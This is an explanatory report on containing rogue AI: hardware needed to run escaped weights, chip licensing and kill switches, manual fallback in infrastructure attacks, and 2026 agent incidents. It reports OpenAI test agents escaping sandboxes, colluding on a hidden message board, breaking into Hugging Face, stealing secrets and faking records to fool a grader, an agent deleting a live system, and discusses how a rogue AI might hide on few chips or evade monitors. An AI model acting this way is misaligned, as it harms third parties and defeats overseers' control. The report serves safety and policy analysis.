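A computer can run a model at a useful speed only if it has enough fast memory for the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of these chips with fast connections between them. Engineers can often compress each weight to half a byte with a small loss of quality, which would reduce the minimum to seven chips.

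The weights also take time to move. Sending 1,000 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. If each copy sent its weights to one new server at a time, the number of copies could double no faster than every 2.2 hours, even if every attempt succeeded. In the infection model for Code-Red, which somewhat overestimates the worm's speed, the number of infected machines doubles about every 14 minutes early on, although almost all the probes fail. Inside a data center, where connections can be a hundred times faster, copying would take little more than a minute, and the number of suitable servers the AI could access would limit its spread.

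Differences between chips also narrow the choice of servers for an escaped copy. About three quarters of Google's AI computing power comes from chips that Google designed, while the other large owners mainly use Nvidia's. Software written for one kind generally needs changes before it runs well on the other. A capable AI might be able to make those changes, so the differences are more likely to delay it than to stop it.

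A rogue AI could do harm without copying itself, by staying on its developer's servers and sending instructions to ordinary computers elsewhere. In that case, the developer or its cloud provider could stop it by shutting down the model in one place, as long as somebody noticed what it was doing.

### How the hardware limit is loosening

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming card could run models that matched the benchmark performance of the world's best models from six to twelve months earlier. Small models may be worse at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, so the true delay could be longer. But if it is close to a year, abilities that need a data center today will be available on a good home computer fairly soon.

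This trend does not shrink a model that has already escaped, and during an outbreak lasting a few days, that model can run only on existing hardware. But over several years, the number of machines that can run a dangerous model grows, and a handful of cloud companies control a smaller share of them.

Anthropic's recent disclosures support this. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some among the most capable in the world. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish wants the threshold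 for regulating large developers' models lowered from 10^26 to 10^25. He said the rules had not covered the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on the higher threshold alone.

These figures are for training a model, which takes far more hardware than running it, but the hardware needs of the two are related. By a common rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of the operations used to train it. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the operations, the model would be about a third of the size. A model that matched the trillion-weight one above would then fit on four H100s instead of 13.

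backslashN (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, argued that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough for dangerous work, if they aren't already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had only spoken of most of its models, so the strongest ones may have needed more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably pays for research and for serving many customers at once, whereas a rogue AI could survive as a single running copy, so the spending is weak evidence of how much hardware such a copy would need.

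Some models are also beyond their makers' control because anyone can download the weights. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had warned that American companies would need years to remove Chinese models of this kind if they had to. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among others. The chairs consider the models a security risk and want to discourage their use, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, these companies would presumably obey an order to remove the models, and a copy held by someone who ignored the order would be harder to remove.

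### Identity checks, suspensions and chip licenses

A cloud company can require customers to prove who they are before it rents them powerful servers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers do this for foreign customers. An AI that tried to rent servers under an invented name might fail the check, but one already working inside a real customer's account would not be checked. The check would still help after an incident, because the provider would know whom to contact about a suspicious account.

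Suspending that account is much less disruptive than switching off a region. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft. It can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a seller's claim about its own product. Axios also points out that there is no single off switch, because an AI with accounts at several companies would keep running until each of them had acted.

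The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organization in Washington, proposed a control that would work even if nobody knew which account the AI was using. Under its 2024 plan, an advanced AI chip would run only with a valid license, so the issuer could stop the chip by refusing to renew its license. Every country with access to such chips would have to agree to build the mechanism in. CNAS says versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated tampering.

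*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) is more pessimistic about controls inside the chip. It gives them its lowest readiness rating, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. The two assessments may be closer than they sound, since a control that works on ordinary customers can still be useless against an intruder with time and skill. The paper gives its highest rating to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and restricting chips at the data center level, for example with off switches. These measures need no new invention, and they work best when a few owners hold most of the chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, so inspectors could account for a large share of its chips by visiting a handful of companies.

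Governments already regulate remote access to some of this hardware. Since November 19, 2026, US rules have required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rules concern trade and national security and don't directly address rogue AI. But data center operators must know who their large customers are to comply, and that knowledge would be useful in an emergency.

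### Objections to central control

A license system would add another single point of failure. Suppose each chip needed a new license every week and requested it only when the old one ran out. If the licensing service failed for 14.5 hours, as AWS did, about 9% of the chips would stop. With daily licenses, about 60% would. Longer licenses reduce this risk but make it slower to stop a rogue AI. If the authorities refused to renew the license of a randomly chosen chip, it would keep running for an average of three and a half days under weekly licenses and half a day under daily ones. Letting chips renew early would protect customers from short outages, but a chip that was refused renewal would then run somewhat longer before stopping.

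Privacy is a separate problem. A provider can learn from identity checks who pays for a server, but not what runs on it. To find that out, the provider might have to look at the work of hospitals, law firms and newspapers, which expect that work to stay private. Barnett and colleagues mention that providers might be able to classify a job from outside measurements instead of reading the data. For instance, a server's power use might show that it was running a large model. But such measurements would hardly distinguish a rogue AI from an authorized copy of the same model, so investigators would still have to look more closely in some cases.

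A government or company that can stop a rogue AI can also use that power against a competitor or a critic. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they describe would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI development, but they argue that regulating a dangerous AI after its release would require far more invasive measures and might not work. This is a reason to build narrow controls early, but it leaves open who should hold them. Requiring several independent officials to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder but would also slow the response.

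In many countries, foreign companies would control access to the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to الاقتصادية. A European government might need their cooperation to cut off a rogue AI, while the US government could pressure them for reasons unrelated to AI. Europe could avoid this dependence by building its own cloud, but a worldwide shutdown would then involve more companies.

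A high market share doesn't give cloud companies equally high coverage, because each can switch off only its own servers. The large carriers in the simulations by Moore and colleagues, by contrast, could filter traffic between other networks. If the five largest owners of AI chips all refused to run a rogue AI, that would not affect the other 29% of the world's AI computing power or the smuggled chips that Epoch AI doesn't count.

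Even so, the five could make a large difference by cutting a rogue AI off from most of the world's AI chips. It would then have fewer places to run and might have to use slower hardware. But to eradicate it, defenders would have to find every copy in the remaining 29%, and a copy the size of the model above needs only 13 chips.

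## Automated industry and the ability to run it by hand

Those 13 chips would also need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people still do most of that work. How long a rogue AI could last without human help therefore depends on automation. So does the physical harm it could do, because software that operates valves, switches or robot arms can misuse them. This risk extends to factories with no outside connection. Stuxnet's makers, for example, aimed it at equipment behind an air gap.

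Automation also makes it more disruptive to switch computers off. If a water company's staff can still work the pumps by hand, the company can disconnect its computers for a week to clear out an intruder. Otherwise, disconnecting the computers stops the water. Manual fallback is the ability to run a service by hand when its computers are off, and several attacks since 2015 have tested it.

### The power cuts in Ukraine

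On December 23, 2015, attackers took remote control of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state. The attackers hit the three companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with staff. They opened breakers, the switches that connect power lines at a substation. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organization SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, reports that at least 27 substations were affected. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) reports more than 50.

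The attackers also tried to delay the repair. They wiped control computers and disabled the devices that passed commands to the substations, so dispatchers couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews at the substations switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers themselves. According to SANS, they restored power to all customers within three to six hours. CISA reported two months later that the companies were still operating under constraints.

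Automation had made the companies vulnerable. SANS and E-ISAC considered them attractive targets because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely. But their crews could still work without the computers. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

A power grid can also keep running for a while after its control computers fail. The SANS analyst had seen many utilities lose these computers without a blackout, because breakers stay open or closed until something moves them. If a utility suspected that a rogue AI had entered its control computers, it could probably disconnect them and keep the power on, at some added risk, as long as it acted before the AI opened any breakers.

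The second attack, on a substation near Kyiv, began at 11:53 p.m. on December 17, 2016. It disconnected about 203 megawatts of demand, or about a fifth of the city's consumption, according to figures in UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*. This time, malware opened the breakers automatically at a preset time. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, from a NATO-affiliated research center, notes that the malware could work on a network with no internet connection. Vsevolod Kovalchuk, the head of the national grid company, said that staff switched to manual operation, began restoring power after 30 minutes and finished within an hour and 15 minutes (Interfax-Ukraine, *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region*, 2016).

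The attackers may have been counting on that response. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes a later analysis by Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos. He believes the malware was also meant to disable devices that protect equipment from excess current, so that restoring power would damage the grid and prolong the outage, perhaps for months. That part failed because of errors in the code, and Slowik isn't sure it would have caused damage even without them. Still, a capable adversary may anticipate manual fallback, so defenders may have to check the safety equipment as well as the computers before they reconnect anything.

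### Norsk Hydro's paper orders

Ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro on March 19, 2019, and locked files on thousands of its computers. To stop the ransomware from spreading, the company shut down its network and servers, which affected operations in 40 countries. Executives couldn't print a warning to staff, so they wrote one by hand and texted photographs of it to managers at other sites (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*).

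The machines that made the aluminum were not directly connected to the company's office systems, so most factories could keep running for a time. Hydro's power stations were unaffected because Norwegian rules require them to have separate systems. But the factories lacked information, such as who had ordered what. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* describes staff searching wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. A plant in Belgium carried on almost as normal because its sales manager distrusted the computers and put a printout of all the orders in a ring binder every Monday.

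After a week, four of the five business areas were producing normally, though two of them needed more manual work than usual (Hydro, 2019). The fifth, which shapes aluminum into products such as profiles, was running at 70–80%. Most of the company went without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Hydro estimates the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, roughly two-fifths of it in the first week. Maersk's staff had also kept much of their business going by hand after NotPetya, but Hydro's case is more informative about machinery.

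Some of Hydro's machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired employees who remembered how came back to help. Halvor Molland, the company's communications chief, wouldn't go as far as the headlines that credited pensioners with saving Hydro. But he told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some factories had automated too much and that it made sense to restore some manual controls. Companies that wait too long to do this will no longer have people who remember how to use the controls.

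Molland also told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents. Authorities who cut off a region's electricity or computing to contain a rogue AI would therefore want to warn factories first, if they had time and could do so without alerting the AI.

### Colonial Pipeline's shutdown

Colonial Pipeline supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast through a 5,500-mile system. On May 7, 2021, it found ransomware in its office systems and shut the pipeline down. The shutdown led to panic buying and higher gasoline prices in more than a dozen states (CBS News). It lasted five days, and the company paid the attackers $4.4 million (JD Supra).

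Colonial's managers, not the ransomware, stopped the fuel, because they didn't know how far the intruders had got. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that the company had also worried about the pipeline's physical security. Staff drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it, over five times its length (Office of Senator Lankford's *Lankford Questions Colonial Pipeline CEO Following Ransomware Cyber Attack*). The company had only about 950 employees (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*), or one for every six miles of pipeline.

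Colonial ran part of the line by hand. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that it moved nearly a million barrels that way within days. But the pipeline carries about 2.5 million barrels a day, so this was less than half of a normal day's supply.

Better preparation might have increased that amount. Federal inspectors visited Colonial's control rooms between January and November 2020 and concluded that the company had probably failed to plan adequately for manual shutdown and restart. They told Colonial this months before the attack, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*. In May 2022 the regulator proposed a penalty of $986,400 and alleged that the poor planning had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown (Luczak, in *PHMSA Issues $1MM Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline*).

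The law firm Vinson & Elkins questioned whether forcing a company to operate manually serves safety when the company would rather assess the situation first (Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*). The objection is fair, since people running a pipeline with fewer instruments could miss a leak. But it is a weaker argument against preparing, because a company that has practiced manual operation can still decide not to use it during an incident.

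| Incident | What stopped | What people did by hand | Duration | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power from at least 27 substations | Closed the breakers | 3 to 6 hours | Power for about 225,000 customers |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Power from one substation | Switched equipment to manual and restored supply | About 1 hour 15 minutes | About a fifth of the city's consumption |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Office systems worldwide and some production | Ran machines and processed orders on paper | 6 to 8 weeks | About 800 million kroner |
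| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The whole pipeline | Moved nearly a million barrels | 5 days | Fuel shortages and a $4.4 million ransom |

The grid crews recovered fastest, partly because their job was simple. Closing a breaker restores power to thousands of homes at once, whereas a factory needs a continuous supply of orders, materials and settings. The Ukrainian attacks were also small relative to a national grid. Nobody has had to run a national grid by hand for weeks, but authorities might need to if they had to keep control computers off while searching for a rogue AI.

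### How much machines still depend on people

The count of 5 million industrial robots doesn't measure how many factories could still run without them. The Hydro and Colonial cases are evidence that companies can lose manual skills or fail to plan for using them, but two cases are too few to establish how common this is.

A different measure is how much a sector could produce if all its workers left. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that every major sector would still produce nothing. Tractors and harvesters do most of the physical work on a farm, for example, but they need people to keep them running. She also points out that farm output would probably fall by well over 90% if people had to give up the machines. A sector can therefore need both its workers and its machines to produce much at all.

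A rogue AI may not be safe to confront even if it needs human workers to survive, because those workers may be unable to run a power station, a warehouse or a hospital without the systems it has entered. Being able to run these facilities by hand helps people in a standoff, where the side that can hold out longer has the advantage.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. They discussed when AI might become what Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep running and increase their numbers if every human died. Such systems would have to maintain their own power plants, mine their own raw materials and make their own chips.

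Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years, and wrote in a January 2026 post that it might arrive within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years earlier, he had seen small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere. He also thinks humanoid robots lack a good enough sense of touch and need to become far cheaper, more durable and easier to repair. Once there is a fully capable prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion practical robots.

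Cotra replies that software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If AI improves as fast as she expects, it will be able to make good use of the robots factories already produce. She also thinks very intelligent systems might manage without humanoid robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

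Part of their disagreement is about how many robots an AI population would need. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made 10 million after about ten years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after nearly 17. Cotra talks of millions of robots, which fits her timeline, but Lee's numbers don't fit it even with production doubling every year. The timing also depends on how long the robots last. If each wore out after a week, it would take a little over 16 years before 10 million were working at once.

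They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because it would have lost thousands of specialists who know how to handle particular machines and problems. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and she expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error.

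Lee also argues that it's often cheaper to have a person do the last 1% of a job than to build a humanoid robot for it. In a factory, a specialized robot may do nearly everything while a person loads the parts and fixes breakdowns. Such jobs are scattered around the world. If AI production needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee therefore doubts that a few thousand people could keep an AI population going, even with an AI directing them through earpieces.

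Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee accepts this. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. Both would change their forecasts in response to robot production, cost and dexterity. Lee would watch humanoids in particular, because he thinks specialized robots could improve rapidly and people would still be needed for some essential jobs.

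For most of the economy, Lee's evidence of slow adoption is stronger than Cotra's case. It is weaker for chip factories and data centers, which AI companies have the money and a strong incentive to automate. But to be self-sufficient, an AI would also need mines, roads and power lines, so the slowest of these to automate could determine how long that takes. Cotra's estimate of 10 years therefore seems too short, though Lee, whose median is 50 years, gives little weight to the possibility that AI will speed up robotics research.

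### Whether needing people makes an AI containable

Dependence on people restricts a rogue AI. Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also end itself. A rogue AI that still needed people would also have a reason to seek control of robots, factories and power supplies, and investigators could watch for such attempts. But Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work.

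Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained how an AI might get that help in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagined AI systems with roughly human abilities working together against humanity. By his estimate, the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money online and recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment. Those people could rent buildings and servers in their own names, making the AI hard for the authorities to find. Karnofsky concedes that people could hinder the AI by shutting down a few large concentrations of servers, and argues that it would want property of its own for this reason.

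In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee disputes Karnofsky's further claim that the AI could build enough military equipment to overpower civilization. A large factory needs permits, and local officials will want to meet whoever runs it. Workers would realize they were building weapons, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airfields first, and secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concludes that governments would notice and stop such a project long before it became a global threat.

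Lee's reply is a better argument against a rogue AI building a robot army than against one hiding on a few chips. The 13 chips in the earlier example draw roughly 9 kilowatts, about as much as a few household ovens. One helper with a lease and a bank account could house them without attracting much attention. One of Lee's readers pointed out that people already earn money through remote jobs and hire workers in cities they never visit, and an AI might do the same. Another noted that computers direct warehouse staff to pick and pack goods, so a rogue AI controlling such a computer might not need willing accomplices.

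People may sustain a rogue AI without knowing it. An engineer at a power station supplies every customer on the grid and can't refuse power to one hidden server. To withdraw their labor from the AI, people would have to find it or cut off everyone in the area. Even a shutdown might fail, because chips can last for years, and an AI that could never make new ones might still outlast any shutdown a city could tolerate.

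Needing people therefore limits a rogue AI's growth more than its survival at a small scale. That limit would weaken if automation reduced the number of people an AI population needs. Cotra told Asterisk that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern. The tens of millions of workers needed today would be far harder to recruit or threaten in secret.

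Lee's preferred safeguard is to keep AI from controlling weapons and important infrastructure. His readers suggested narrower rules, such as letting only on-site operators control repair robots. One objected that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, and proposed instead banning robots with human-level dexterity, which is easier to see. Such a ban would be very expensive and would have to hold worldwide. Requiring power companies and factories to practice manual operation would cost much less and would also help against ordinary attackers, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building the robots.

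## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

Today's AI agents still depend on people and on their developers' servers, but some have got past the restrictions their developers set. In the largest known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Both companies and a group of outside investigators have published accounts of it, so dates and numbers on detection and isolation are now available for AI agents as well as for worms and botnets.

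### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a particular program and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed-off virtual computers that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal server, which could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to leave messages for one another on the server and send internet requests through it.

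Many of the agents on this message board had tasks that may be impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. On July 10, an agent found the login credentials of several Hugging Face users on the open internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used credentials like these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on its servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, this affected 41 data-processing servers, and agents downloaded four private collections of code.

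Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

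The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI graded the test. They had worked out the hidden codes by an unintended route and expected a grader to reject the codes for that reason. OpenAI's grader did not check how the codes were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and stopped.

The investigators had only six days and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, so they expect some errors. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators' counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives, because the counts come from simple searches of the server's records.

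### Who noticed, and when

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and the internet | The warning didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| June 27 | A monitor reported suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's network | Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | A monitor raised an alert after agents had overloaded the shared server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7 |
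| By July 13 | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the break-in | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
| July 19 | A monitor reported odd account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, when responders found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had first gained unintended internet access through the server on May 26, and the shutdown began almost eight weeks later, on July 19. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

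Hugging Face was quicker. The agents were in its systems for roughly two and a half days, according to the company's write-up, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, and this system flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

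Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Open weights sped up the defense in this case, though they also make a dangerous model harder to withdraw.

### Two companies with half a response each

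Hugging Face could lock the agents out but didn't know whose they were. OpenAI was running them and could switch them off, but it hadn't noticed what they were doing. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The companies connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so (reconstructed in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents to their operator on July 13, OpenAI might have stopped them almost a week earlier.

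After the alert on July 19, the agents still had five and a half hours to act. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a slow response can also put the monitoring at risk.

The attack on Hugging Face had mostly subsided before the company cut the agents off. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but don't know what it was. Defenders seem to have had some luck, as they did with WannaCry's kill switch.

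The most important connection was the shared server, which linked agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart and gave them access to the internet. From there, the agents took over a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Connections also helped the defenders. Hugging Face canceled the stolen credentials remotely and asked Modal to shut the agents out of the rented machine. Within hours, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created.

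### Switching the agents off at their source

The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The programs they placed on Hugging Face's servers only carried out instructions, like the infected machines in a botnet, and OpenAI's technical report mentions no theft of the models' weights. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by stopping its own tests, without searching other servers for copies. This makes the incident weak evidence about how hard a rogue AI system is to eradicate, although it is good evidence about detection.

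The shutdown also caused unusually little disruption. It interrupted a test and a research model, and no customer lost a service. OpenAI had to delay other research, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company would find it much harder to switch off a model that hospitals or banks were using.

Even under these favorable conditions, OpenAI took some time to find every running version of the model. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model and closely related models. Six days later it found another version still running, with little traffic. There's no sign that this version was misbehaving, but OpenAI had overlooked it in its own data centers. A model hidden in another company's data centers would be harder to find.

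The attacking agents left keys and code in the shared server's storage. On July 19, agents running on a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access. To eradicate a rogue AI, defenders would have to remove what it had made and stolen as well as the AI itself. Hugging Face did this on its own systems by rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials.

### Anthropic's search for escapes

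According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company used automated monitors to search transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models for escapes. In the tests that ran inside its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems that were off limits. Models had exploited various errors in the sandboxes' setup, but none of this compromised a system outside them.

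Searching transcripts can also find behavior too slight to trigger an alert. The alerts at OpenAI came from network scanning, an overloaded server and unusual account activity, all signs of agents doing a lot at once. A rogue AI that did only a little each day might escape this kind of monitoring for months.

### The Kiro disruption at AWS

An outage at AWS in December 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that Kiro decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon rejects this account and blames an employee's mistake in setting up access controls. It says the disruption affected only a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The region was in mainland China.

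If Amazon's description is right, the outage was far smaller than the one in October 2025. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree less about the cause than GeekWire's report of an "unusually pointed" rebuttal might suggest. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved but says this was a coincidence because any other tool, or a person, could have caused the same problem. The Financial Times may be right that the agent chose a drastic step. On either account, stricter permissions would have prevented the damage.

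Kiro apparently used access that Amazon's own staff had given it, so it's doubtful that it counts as a rogue AI. The case still shows that an agent can cause an outage without breaking through any barrier, and that monitoring only for escapes would not detect this.

### Faster emergency brakes

After the Hugging Face attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. The companies have therefore also tried to shut agents down sooner after they escape.

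OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not used them on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

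In June, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff must stop a test unless they can show that the alarm is false.

If notifying staff and checking the alert each took the full half hour, the reaction time would be an hour. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's internal credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the company's servers first leaked secret data. The agents ran their first command on one of those servers 11 hours later. A response after an hour would have been too late to keep the credentials off the board, but early enough to prevent most of the damage.

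OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had regained internet access three days before the breach and wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI was judging its monitors on an incident it had already studied, and it had improved their ability to spot this kind of behavior for its investigation. The monitors may do worse on an incident that looks different.

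OpenAI's system also depends on staff to respond. The company is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. Anthropic already has an automatic shutdown for its test environments. A classifier monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic can let the classifier act without human approval because a false alarm interrupts only one test. But an agent that is allowed on the internet can still do something wrong there without trying to escape, such as submitting false information to a website.

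Monitors that read an agent's reasoning work only if the agent writes down what it is really doing, as the agents in July did. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but the aim was to fool the test's grader, and they did not try to hide their reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but investigators can't assume that an agent's logs are accurate.

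An AI trying to deceive people would be harder to catch. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### How agents differ from malware

One patch protected a machine against every copy of Code-Red. OpenAI made a similar repair on July 6 when it rebuilt the shared server. This closed the route agents had used to become administrators, and three early attempts to reach the internet through the new server failed. Testing resumed on July 7, and less than a day later, just after midnight UTC, an agent was on the internet again.

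Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but agents had set up another by the afternoon of July 8. They may have done so quickly because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed, and the training had rewarded some of this behavior. If so, the tendency to look for such a channel was in the model's weights, and repairing the server could not have removed it.

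The agents also learned from one another. Early on July 11, when about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack, one of them found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon, the vast majority had joined in. Conficker's copies could not improve themselves and relied on their operator to write new versions. In the infection model, each worm copy makes new contacts at a fixed rate, β. A group of agents that shares its discoveries can raise that rate during the outbreak, so a reaction time that was short enough at the start may be too long within days.

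Cooperation made individual agents less important. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger computing budget, and the newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to run experiments whose results would help the group. Stopping one agent would not have removed what it had already shared.

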